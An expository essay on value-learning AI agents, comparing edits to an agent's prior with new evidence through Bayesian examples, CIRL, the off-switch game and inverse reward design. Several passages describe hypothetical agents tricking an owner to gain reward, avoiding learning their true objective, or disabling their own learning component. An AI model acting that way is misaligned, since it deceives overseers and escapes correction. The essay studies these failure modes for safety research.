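# Editing a value-learning agent's prior compared with giving it new evidence

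## Agents that are unsure of their own objective

Value learning is an approach to designing artificial agents that start with a set of candidate objectives rather than a single fixed one. The agent assigns each candidate a probability of being the objective it should serve, and revises these probabilities as it observes what people do and say. So far, researchers have studied the approach mostly in theory and in small simulated worlds. People can redirect such an agent in two ways. Its overseers can give it new evidence, which it weighs and may later discount, or its engineers can rewrite the assumptions it uses to weigh evidence.

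The case for having an agent learn its objective starts with how hard it is to write one down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) discusses an older proposal to train a simple system to recognise happiness in faces and voices, then build a powerful one that brings about as much recognised happiness as it can. The easiest way for the powerful system to score well is to manufacture vast numbers of smiling animatronic figures. Forbidding animatronics would only lead it to another shortcut, because the goal still leaves out most of what people care about.

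Rewarding the system for good behaviour has a different problem. A reinforcement learner learns to get as much of a reward signal as it can, and the signal itself is its goal. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an owner who calls the AI's good actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, and tricking the owner into saying it would work as well as earning it. A value learner treats the word as evidence of what its goal is, so it gains nothing from trickery, which would only make the evidence less reliable.

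### Dewey's agent

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the idea its standard form. The designer supplies a pool of possible utility functions (a utility function puts a number on every way things could go) and a rule for how probable each one is, given everything the agent has seen and done. To choose an action, as *Value learners & wireheading* explains in plain language, the agent runs through every history that might follow and adds up:

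value of action a = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

Here h is a possible history and u is a candidate objective. The inner sum averages the worth of a history over the candidate objectives, and the outer sum averages the result over the histories that the action might lead to. Because the inner sum weights each objective by P(u | h), the agent scores a possible future with the probabilities it would hold if that future came about, not the ones it holds today.

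An agent that is unsure of its objective may choose not to learn it if it judges the results of asking by its present, undecided values. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent split 50–50 between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which value is right. If it asks, half the time it will hear "cake" and bake one, which its present values count as worth 0.5. The other half, it will hear "death" and cause three, worth 1.5. Asking therefore averages 1, while causing three deaths without asking gets 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Dewey's method scores each outcome at its full worth in the world where the matching value is right, so the cake counts as 1 and the deaths as 3. Asking then averages 2, while not asking still gets 1.5, so the agent asks.

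Soares describes a system similar to the faulty agent. It rates outcomes, and its ratings change whenever it receives new training data, but nothing in its design makes it value those changes. If it currently rates animatronics highly and foresees that more data would lower that rating, it may remove the part of itself that learns.

Correct scoring is not quite enough either. If Armstrong's agent can foresee that the answer will be "cake" but stays at 50–50 unless it asks, it still does better by its own standards if it doesn't ask. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs rule this out because the average of the probabilities the agent expects to hold later must equal the probability it holds now. Armstrong requires this equality whatever action the agent takes, and conditional on any fact it might learn.

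### What stays fixed

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, presents a dilemma about whether anything can learn a final goal. If an agent revises its goal for a reason, the goal must have fallen short of some background standard, and that standard then looks like the real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

In value learning, the agent's final goal is usually to serve the true objective, whatever that is. This goal stays fixed while the agent's opinion about the true objective changes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee. The robot should have "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human" rather than want coffee itself, and it should get better at meeting that objective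 as it learns what the human's reward is. *Superintelligence 21* compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs.

Petersen is less sure that the line is so clear. People who work out what they really want seem to be doing something between discovering a final end and finding the means to a vaguer one, and Petersen thinks a learning machine would be in much the same position. This view has some merit, because "serve the true objective" is nearly empty until somebody specifies what counts as a sign of the true objective. Petersen finds it a mystery how a designer could specify that in any detail. Whatever the designer specifies will settle much of what the agent ends up pursuing, and it matters more than any single candidate objective.

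### Prior, interpretation rule and posterior

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, has two inputs. The **prior over objectives** is the set of probabilities the agent gives its candidate objectives before seeing the evidence. The **interpretation rule**, which statisticians call the likelihood, gives the probability of each possible observation under each candidate. The agent multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the actual observation under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one. These new probabilities are the **posterior**, and they serve as the prior for the next observation.

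Writers on value learning use the word "prior" in both a narrow and a wide sense. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* represents uncertainty about the reward as a probability distribution over reward functions, which is the narrow sense. *Superintelligence 21* uses the wide sense, describing an agent with a prior over possible worlds and over the correct values given each world. Because what people say and do is part of the world, this prior already includes how their behaviour relates to the true objective. Here, **value-learning prior** has the wide sense and includes both the weights the agent gives to possible objectives before seeing the evidence and the rule it uses to interpret that evidence. An engineer could alter either part, with different results.

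In practice, most of the difficulty is in the interpretation rule. Standard methods for inferring values from behaviour assume that people act effectively to get what they want, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes, and people often don't. The discussion attached to *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on inferring a whole utility function from human behaviour, reaches a similar conclusion: the system can do better than people would do for themselves only if someone builds in a good model of their mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025) address part of this problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. A person rating an AI system may have false beliefs about what the system did, and a learner that models those beliefs can learn more from the rating.

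### People as a source of evidence

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models this as a two-player game in which only the human knows the reward function, but both players receive the human's reward. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The CIRL paper proves that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's current belief about the reward, so how the robot came by that belief makes no further difference to what it should do.

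*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same thinking to shutdown. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, which lets the human switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 6 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the true value and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 8 on average, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore has an incentive of 2 to leave the switch alone and wait rather than go ahead.

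That incentive depends on how the robot interprets the switch. If it thinks the human presses at random, a press gives it no information about the action's value, and waiting is never better than the better of its other two options. If the human makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the human's error rate. The paper's example is that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain about the value of its action has no reason to wait unless the human is perfectly rational.

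A designer could try to make a robot more deferential by making it less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs the robot to believe that its information about the customer is noisier than it really is. The robot becomes more willing to wait, but also less useful. Its usefulness peaks when its uncertainty matches what a correct Bayesian calculation would give. This intervention changes the robot's interpretation rule without giving it any new information from the customer.

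### A written goal as an observation

The agents discussed so far learn from human behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extends this treatment to the reward function the designer wrote. An ordinary agent takes that function as the definition of its goal, but the agent in this paper takes it as an observation about what the designer wanted. It assumes that the designer wrote the function with particular situations in mind and could have made mistakes.

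"Inverse Reward Design" uses the running example of a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer, Alice, writes a reward that works well on the terrain she has in mind. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't reflect how she would want the robot to treat it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through.

The interpretation rule in *Inverse Reward Design* is that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, where "good" means good by the true reward. Let w be a candidate for the true reward, expressed as a list of weights on features such as steps over grass. Let v be the reward Alice wrote and M the training environment. Write φ(v) for the average feature totals that a robot would run up by pursuing v in M. Then:

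P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ(v))

The product w·φ(v) is how well the resulting behaviour scores by w. The number β stands for how good a designer the agent takes Alice to be: at zero her choice of reward carries no information, and at high values she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(w | v, M) ∝ [exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice might have written, so dividing by it makes their probabilities sum to 1 for each w. P(w) is the prior over objectives.

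The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ(v) is zero for every reward Alice could have written, and the lava weight in w is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula. For any given setting of the other weights, Alice's reward therefore leaves the agent's beliefs about lava unchanged from the prior. This is correct because she wasn't thinking about lava, and her reward is no guide to what she wants done about it.

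Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with lava in 5% of the test cells. They paired it with cautious planning, in which the robot judges a route by the worst of a sample of plausible reward functions. A robot that maximised its average reward would instead act as if that average were certain, so its uncertainty would not make it cautious. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took its stated reward literally, even when it had no built-in way of telling lava from other ground. It did worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target. The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

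An agent can thus treat a goal that somebody gives it as fallible evidence about its objective. But to treat Alice's reward this way, the agent needs P(w) and β, and the formula takes both as given, not as statements that somebody may have got wrong. The paper warns that the method fails if the prior gives no weight to anything close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also takes a prior over true rewards as given.

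### Two objectives and an overseer

A much smaller case is enough to compare the two kinds of change. An agent has two candidate objectives, A and B, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A human overseer reports which one is correct. Under the agent's interpretation rule, the overseer is right 90% of the time, whichever objective is correct. The overseer reports "B".

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the ratio of the two probabilities. The odds of B to A start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 1:4. A report of "B" has probability 0.9 if B is correct and 0.1 if A is, so it is nine times as likely under B. Bayes' rule in odds form multiplies the old odds by that likelihood ratio:

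1:4 × 9 = 9:4

B now has a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69. This result depends heavily on the interpretation rule. If the agent had assumed the overseer was right only 60% of the time, the ratio would have been 1.5 and B's probability would have reached about 0.27.

The example also has the property that Armstrong asks for. Before the report, the agent assigns probability 0.26 to hearing "B" and 0.74 to hearing "A". A report of "B" would raise the probability of B to 0.69, and a report of "A" would lower it to about 0.03. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely each report is, equals B's initial probability of 0.2.

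An engineer could reach the same figure without the overseer by setting the agent's stored probability for B to 0.69. The CIRL result implies that two robots in the same situation, with the same belief about the objective, have the same best next move. What, then, is the difference between an agent that reached 0.69 by weighing a report and one that has only the number?

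## What a prior edit can change

An engineer can change different parts of a value-learning agent's prior. Setting B's stored probability to 0.69 changes a weight. The engineer could also remove an objective from the agent's list, or rewrite the rule the agent uses to interpret what people do. The resulting agents may behave alike right after the edit, but later evidence affects them very differently.

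### Weights on the candidate objectives

Moving B from 0.2 to 0.69 takes the odds of B to A from 1:4 to 9:4, so the edit multiplies the odds by nine. Evidence multiplies the odds too, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. If the agent goes on to make observations with likelihood ratios L₁, L₂ and so on, it ends up at:

odds of B to A = 9 × 1/4 × L₁ × L₂ × …

Suppose A is correct, so the edit was a mistake. The agent proposes plans that would serve B, and the overseer protests or approves each one. Under the agent's interpretation rule, a protest has probability 0.75 if A is correct and 0.25 if B is. Each protest therefore divides the odds of B by three. Two protests lower the odds of B from 9:4 back to 1:4, which is a probability of 0.2.

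The two protests return the edited agent to its odds from before the edit, but the edit still has an effect. An unedited agent that heard the same protests would now be at 1:36, which puts the probability of B at about 0.03. The edited agent's odds stay nine times as high however much evidence the two agents share, but that factor eventually stops mattering. After ten protests, the edited agent gives B about 4 chances in 100,000 and the unedited agent gives it about 4 in a million, and hardly any decision would depend on the difference.

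A bigger edit takes more protests to cancel, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the edit's size. A ninefold edit takes two protests, and a millionfold edit takes thirteen.

### When agents with different weights come to agree

The edited and unedited agents are two observers with different priors who watch the same events, a case statisticians have long studied. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic result in 1962, and Nielsen and Stewart give its conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Both observers must receive the same growing stream of evidence, which must eventually settle every question at issue, and neither may give probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. Each then assigns probability 1 to their opinions merging, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event shrinks towards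 zero.

This guarantee is relative to the observers' own probabilities. Nielsen and Stewart point out that it doesn't cover a world to which the observers gave zero probability. But an edit that changes only the weights can easily meet the condition about zeros. If the list of objectives is finite and the engineer leaves every weight above zero, both agents still consider the same things possible.

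Merging can be slow. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. The coin's true rate is 65%. A coin with one fixed rate falls outside the 1962 theorem, but a related result about large samples covers it. After 600 flips both forecasts are close to the truth, and the distance between their beliefs about the whole future, on a scale from 0 to 1, has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. In a second simulation, the coin's rate is drawn from the sceptic's prior, and after 2,000 flips the distance is below 0.30 in 68% of runs. The slowest runs have coins that almost never land heads, a possibility the optimist gave almost no weight. An edit that gives the true objective very little weight would slow an agent's learning in the same way.

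The hardest condition to meet in value learning is that the evidence must eventually settle every question at issue. The agent is trying to learn which objective is correct, but it observes only behaviour. Under the theorem, the two agents will come to agree about future behaviour, but they will also agree about the objective only if different objectives would produce different behaviour.

### Objectives the agent has ruled out

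Now suppose the engineer deletes A from the list, so that its probability goes from 0.8 to 0 and B's goes to 1. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no evidence can raise A's above zero. If the overseer now reports "A" a hundred times, the agent concludes that an overseer who is right 90% of the time has made a hundred mistakes in a row. If the engineer had instead left A a probability of one in a million, seven reports would have raised it to 0.83.

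Dennis Lindley used the name Cromwell's rule for the advice to give nothing a prior probability of zero unless it is logically impossible (Cook, 2008, *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*). The name comes from Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In Cook's example, someone who starts out sure that a drunk can't predict coin flips will remain sure, however many flips the drunk gets right.

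Even very surprising evidence can't raise the probability of an objective that starts at zero. When people learn something they had thought almost impossible, they lose confidence in most of what they believed and become much more confident in whatever is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this effect and notes that hypotheses starting at zero are the exception. If the agent sees something that is impossible under every objective on its list, Bayes' rule requires it to divide by zero and gives no answer. Philosophers have proposed ways to update on events of probability zero, but Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, finds that they help only temporarily.

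Only another prior edit can restore a deleted objective or add one that was never on the list. Suppose people want C, but the agent has only heard of A and B. It will come to favour whichever of the two better predicts behaviour driven by C. QuantEcon mentions a similar case, in which an agent believes that its data come from one of two sources when they come from a mixture of both. The agent becomes confident in the source that is closer to the mixture, but its forecasts stay wrong, and updating by Bayes' rule doesn't reveal that the list was too short.

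A deletion may also make the agent less willing to wait for a human in the off-switch game, because an agent with one objective left is much closer to certain about the value of its actions.

Designers can't follow Cromwell's rule everywhere. If a weight in a reward function can be any real number, an ordinary continuous prior gives each exact value probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart note that some zeros are unavoidable in large enough spaces of possibilities. With reward functions like this, the deletions to worry about are those that remove a whole range, such as every reward function that penalises driving over lava.

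### The rule that interprets evidence

Suppose instead that the engineer leaves the weights and the list unchanged but reverses the rule for protests. The agent now thinks a protest has probability 0.25 if A is correct and 0.75 if B is, so it in effect treats a protest as approval. A is still the correct objective, and the overseer protests honestly. The table shows the probability of B for each agent.

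| Agent | No protests | 2 protests | 5 protests | 10 protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000004 |
| Odds of B raised ninefold | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 0.00004 |
| A deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Protest rule reversed | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |

On the day of the edit, the agent with the reversed rule looks exactly like the unedited one. Two protests take it to 0.69, the figure the weight edit produced immediately. Each further protest moves it further in the wrong direction, worsening its odds relative to the unedited agent's by another factor of nine. If an overseer notices the problem and objects more often, the agent gets worse faster.

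The reversed agent is still following the rules of probability. Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence pushes two disagreeing Bayesian observers further apart exactly when it lowers the claim's probability for the one who already thought it less likely and raises it for the other. In their example, two pollsters learn who won the primaries in an election where each of two parties had two candidates. One thinks the first party picked its weaker candidate, and lowers their estimate of the party's chance of winning from 5/12 to 1/3. The other thinks the party picked its stronger candidate, and raises their estimate from 7/12 to 2/3.

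The reversed agent forecasts badly at first, giving a protest a 35% chance when the unedited agent gives it 65%. After five protests, the reversed agent puts the chance of another at 74% and the unedited agent puts it at 75%. Their forecasts no longer reveal the edit, even though the two agents disagree almost completely about what the overseer wants. In an essay on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that machine learning is good at getting observed signals right, but has less to offer on whether a model has correctly inferred what it can't observe.

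An engineer can also flatten the rule so that the agent thinks protests are equally likely under A and B. Every protest then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agent learns nothing from it. Its weights stay as they were when the rule changed, so flattening the rule can make a weight edit permanent.

A learner can end up believing the opposite of the truth even if nobody reverses a sign on purpose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a shopper picks the product in flashy packaging because they had no real way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot believes the person gave the worst possible feedback for the true reward, so it updates strongly towards the opposite. Some kinds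 of error do much more damage than others, which suggests that a designer who can't get the options right could at least choose the safer kinds of error.

### Objectives that no behaviour can separate

The reversed agent and the unedited agent came to predict the same behaviour but drew opposite conclusions from it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general.

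In this model, a person has a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense, habits and biases. The model also assumes that the learner knows the person's complete policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any real learner would know. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The learner has to find the right pair.

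Every reward function turns out to fit. For any R at all, there is a planner that ignores R and simply outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate pairs:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. The person is perfectly rational and wants precisely what they do.
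- An anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same reward function negated. The person hates what they do and always picks the worst option.

The sensible account of the person, whatever it is, also has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour. In the counterpart, the reward is negated and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, so the two changes cancel out.

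Preferring the simplest explanation favours the degenerate pairs and doesn't distinguish what people want from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Applying p to R in any pair that fits produces π in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs are little more than π with a few lines of code around it, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The sensible pair has to specify more, for instance how far an irrelevant number will shift the price a person is willing to pay, and why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Negating both parts of this pair adds only a couple of minus signs, so the negated pair is almost as simple.

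The claims about the degenerate pairs and the negated twin have proofs, which assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as how much people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and even within one person. Someone could also invent a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character name, but they would have to know the pair first.

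The learner's regret, which is the shortfall between what its policy achieves and the best that was possible, could be large. Building on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the learner adopts, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The learner can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

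Evidence reduces the effect of an edited weight only when it distinguishes between the objectives. If two explanations predict the same behaviour, every observation has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between them, so a ninefold edit keeps its full effect even after a million observations, with B still at 0.69.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, compares this with physics. No experiment can shift the odds between general relativity and a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around just as general relativity predicts. The choice between them doesn't matter because they make the same predictions, but an AI may act very differently depending on which explanation of a person's preferences it accepts. A reply under the post gives the example of somebody who drinks coffee every morning. They may want the coffee, or they may wish they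 drank less but be unable to wake up without it, and a helpful AI would do different things in the two cases. Because behavior fits more than one explanation, an AI could also conclude that people want heroin and are making a mistake by never trying it.

### Whether a few assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that an agent given a small set of these assumptions could learn the rest from data.

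This reply is strong against the worst cases. The single assumption that people protest more when things go against their wishes is enough to rule out the reversed rule in the A/B example. Ruling out the person who wants nothing, or the one who hates everything they do, seems to take little more.

Choosing between two explanations is harder when both are sensible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house and calls. Perhaps she wants the money, and judges from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and judges from his confident play that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same call. Looking at how Alice reached her decision could settle the matter, since she would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. But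 this requires already knowing what her internal states represent, which takes another assumption. In practice one would watch Alice in other games, but people's interpretations of those games also depend on many normative assumptions.

Lang and Forré's work on raters' false beliefs shows more exactly how much the assumptions must contain. In one of their examples, people rating a simulated robot hand from video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so a learner should interpret their praise as praise for grasping. To draw such conclusions in general, Lang and Forré first assume that the learner knows which features people care about, how much of each feature any course of events contains, and what people come to believe from each thing they are shown. Even then, some ambiguity about people's values can remain, but it disappears if, for example,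 people's beliefs about what they see are varied enough to span every combination of features that could occur.

These few assumptions require a great deal. Lang and Forré then relax them by allowing the learner's model to differ from the real person's beliefs, provided it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from large pretrained AI models, but describe this proposal as preliminary.

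A few normative assumptions probably rule out the absurd explanations. But these assumptions are part of the value-learning prior, so they don't make it self-correcting. An engineer can edit them, and behaviour alone can't reveal a mistaken edit.

### How accurate the model of people has to be

If designers must supply a model of human behaviour, it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, mostly assume that people act optimally, or that they are "Boltzmann-rational" and choose better actions with higher probability, or that they pursue reward while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. None of these is true of people. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the kinds of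 error that each assumption can tolerate. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also starts from the concern that human behaviour is much more complex than any of these models.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) presents a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. The discouraging theorem applies whenever actions vary continuously, as in steering. For any model of the person, any set of observed actions and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every situation but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest that the space of rewards allows.

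The proof constructs a hypothetical person who behaves just as the model predicts, except when their true reward lies in one small range. Then they are vastly more likely to take the exact action that the learner happened to observe. This exception is so narrow that it barely changes their overall behaviour. But it makes the observed action strong evidence that their reward lies in that range, and a learner whose model leaves out the exception misses this evidence entirely.

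Real people are unlikely to be built like that. The encouraging theorem assumes a kind of smoothness that rules such spikes out (the technical term is strong log-concavity). Roughly, if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never causes them to switch to vanilla. Under this assumption:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

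Here c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. The error in the human model is the gap between predicted and actual behaviour, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the situations the person meets. If the condition holds, improving the human model tightens the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be.

Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated people who underestimated chance, cared too much about the near future, or were still learning the game. They also recorded ten real people playing, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the learner's model came closer to the person's real behaviour, and small errors in the model never produced a disastrous reward.

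This is good news for value learning, but the games were simple and the learner had very little to infer. In Lunar Lander, it had to infer only the location of the pad. The smoothness condition also fails in some ordinary-looking problems, including a navigation example in the paper's appendix. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the limit when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it. The alternative, learning people's biases from data instead of assuming them, is difficult without prior knowledge, according to an earlier attempt they cite.

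Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that the learner's mistaken assumptions do more harm than people's irrationality. In randomly generated decision problems and a driving task, assuming Boltzmann rationality when the person was irrational in some other way reduced accuracy far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. A learner that assumes the person saw both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

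People often choose things as a means to something else. Somebody may pick vegetables over ice cream for their health and dislike every bite. A common method of learning rewards from people's choices makes the more innocent-looking assumption that people choose only by immediate reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) work out what can follow from this assumption in a world with three states. The starting state gives no reward, and leaving it takes a long time, say 15 steps on average. It leads to a stopover with a reward of −1 per step, then to a goal that gives a reward of 20 and sends the agent back to the start. The best policy is to keep moving, which yields an average reward of about 1.1 per step.

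A person who looks ahead will rate the stopover highly because the goal comes next. Given unlimited data on such a person's choices, the standard method learns rewards of about 0, 16.8 and 18.9 for the three states, up to an additive constant. An agent that maximises these rewards will stay at the stopover forever, since staying earns it 16.8 per step and going round earns about 2.1. Under the person's own rewards, staying earns −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world.

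More choices from the same person can't fix this, because the method has already had unlimited data. Somebody has to change the interpretation rule, and a partial fix may not be enough. Suppose a better rule gets the start and the goal exactly right and gives the stopover only a twentieth of the goal's reward. If leaving the start takes 20 steps or more on average, the agent still stays at the stopover.

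## When a change in belief counts as an observation

When an engineer gives the agent at the stopover a better interpretation rule, the agent's beliefs about people change even though it has seen nothing new about them. An overseer's report changes the agent's beliefs by giving it new information. Most people would call the report learning and the new rule an alteration, but it is hard to say exactly how they differ. In the example with objectives A and B, either a report or a keystroke can raise B's probability from 0.2 to 9/13, or about 0.69.

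### Whether the numbers give an edit away

An edit may move probabilities in ways that evidence never could. Philosophers have studied this possibility because people often learn without being able to state what they learned. Richard Jeffrey pointed out that someone who sees a piece of furniture in a dimly lit room may become more confident about its colour without becoming certain of anything. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, calls cases like this black box learning. We know the beliefs before and after, but we have no stated observation to use in Bayes' rule.

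Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out in 1982 which of these shifts could be ordinary Bayesian updating on some event, including an event that the agent has no words for. Let P(ω) be the probability of a possibility ω before the shift and P′(ω) its probability afterwards. A suitable event exists exactly when there is a number K such that:

P′(ω) ≤ K × P(ω) for every ω

A change in belief from P to P′ can come from an observation exactly when there is a single finite K such that P′(ω) ≤ K × P(ω) for every possibility ω. If the agent updates on an event E, the probability that ω and E are both true can't exceed the probability of ω alone. So P(E) × P′(ω) ≤ P(ω), and the condition holds with K = 1/P(E). Conversely, given such a K, one can define an event whose probability under each ω is P′(ω) / (K × P(ω)). This ratio is never above 1, and updating on the event produces exactly P′.

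The edit to 0.69 passes this test. B's probability grows by a factor of about 3.5 and A's shrinks. The invented event is certain if B is correct and has a 1 in 9 chance if A is correct, so it multiplies the odds of B by nine, just as the overseer's report does. Deleting A also passes, because B's probability grows fivefold and the matching event could only have happened if B were correct.

On a finite list, the condition holds exactly when no objective's probability rises from zero. Restoring A after its deletion therefore fails the condition, and so does adding a new objective C. On an infinite list, the condition can fail even if every objective starts with some probability. Suppose the nth objective has probability 1/2ⁿ and an engineer changes this to 1/(n(n+1)). The 20th objective's probability grows about 2,500-fold and the 30th's more than a million-fold. This factor keeps increasing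 without limit, so no single K works for every objective.

The same test works for an edit to the interpretation rule if each possibility combines an objective with the overseer's response. When the protest rule is reversed, the agent's probability that A is correct and the overseer approves a single plan rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and its probability that B is correct and the overseer protests rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The other two combinations become less likely. With K = 3, the reversal could have been an observation. Over ten plans, K has to be 59,049, so the observation would need a prior probability of at most 1 in 59,049. If the reversal covers an unlimited series of plans, no K is large enough. In principle, the test can therefore be used to distinguish a permanent reversal from learning, but not over any fixed number of plans.

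Huttegger extends the theorem to an agent that could end up with any of several sets of beliefs. Learning which of several events occurred could produce all of these sets if and only if the agent's present beliefs are a weighted average of them. If an engineer is going to set B to 0.69 whatever happens, the change fails this stricter test, because the average of the possible later values is 0.69 and the present value is 0.2.

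A change in B can still pass without any learning. An engineer could roll a hundred-sided die and set B to 9/13 on 26 of its faces and to 1/37 on the other 74. The average is 0.2, as required. The agent could reach the same two probabilities, with the same chances, by listening to the overseer, but the die has nothing to do with which objective is correct.

Huttegger accepts that passing the test is at most a necessary condition for learning, because the events in the larger space may be mathematical inventions. In one of the paper's examples, the agent could end up in either of two states of belief, and in each it would be 90% confident that it was in the other. Both states are clearly flawed, but a prior somewhere between them passes the test.

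The theorem also applies to a machine that Brian Skyrms imagined. Its engineer can see no reason for the shifts in its probabilities, but at the level of machine code it is updating on an event in the normal way. Shifts can be explained this way when Huttegger's condition holds. The agent edited by die roll meets the condition, but its probabilities did not actually shift through such an update.

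### Trusting a later belief

The trouble with the die is that ending up at 0.69 has no connection with B being correct. To express this, the agent needs beliefs about its own later beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which connects the two:

P(X | my later probability for X will be r) = r

Someone who satisfies Reflection treats their later self as an expert. If they learned that they will later be 70% confident of rain tomorrow evening, they would become 70% confident now. The agent that listens to the overseer satisfies Reflection, because B is correct in 9/13 of the cases in which the agent ends up 9/13 confident in B. With the die, B is correct in only a fifth of those cases, so the agent violates Reflection. Huttegger shows that the averaging condition leads to Reflection if the agent's possibilities include which beliefs it will end up with and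 its later self is certain what those beliefs are.

Van Fraassen proposed Reflection as a requirement of rationality for everyone. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, objects with the case of a driver who is sure that after ten drinks they couldn't drive safely but would think they could. If the driver knows they will have ten drinks tonight, perhaps against their will, Reflection requires them to trust that later opinion and believe now that they will be safe to drive.

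In 1991, David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. According to Reflection, someone who learns that they are about to take LSQ should immediately become 99% confident that they can fly. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects this and five other kinds of counterexample, including ordinary forgetting. For example, a diner might see spaghetti on their plate and know that they will later remember only that they eat spaghetti one night in ten. This doesn't give them a reason to be only 10% confident now that they are having spaghetti.

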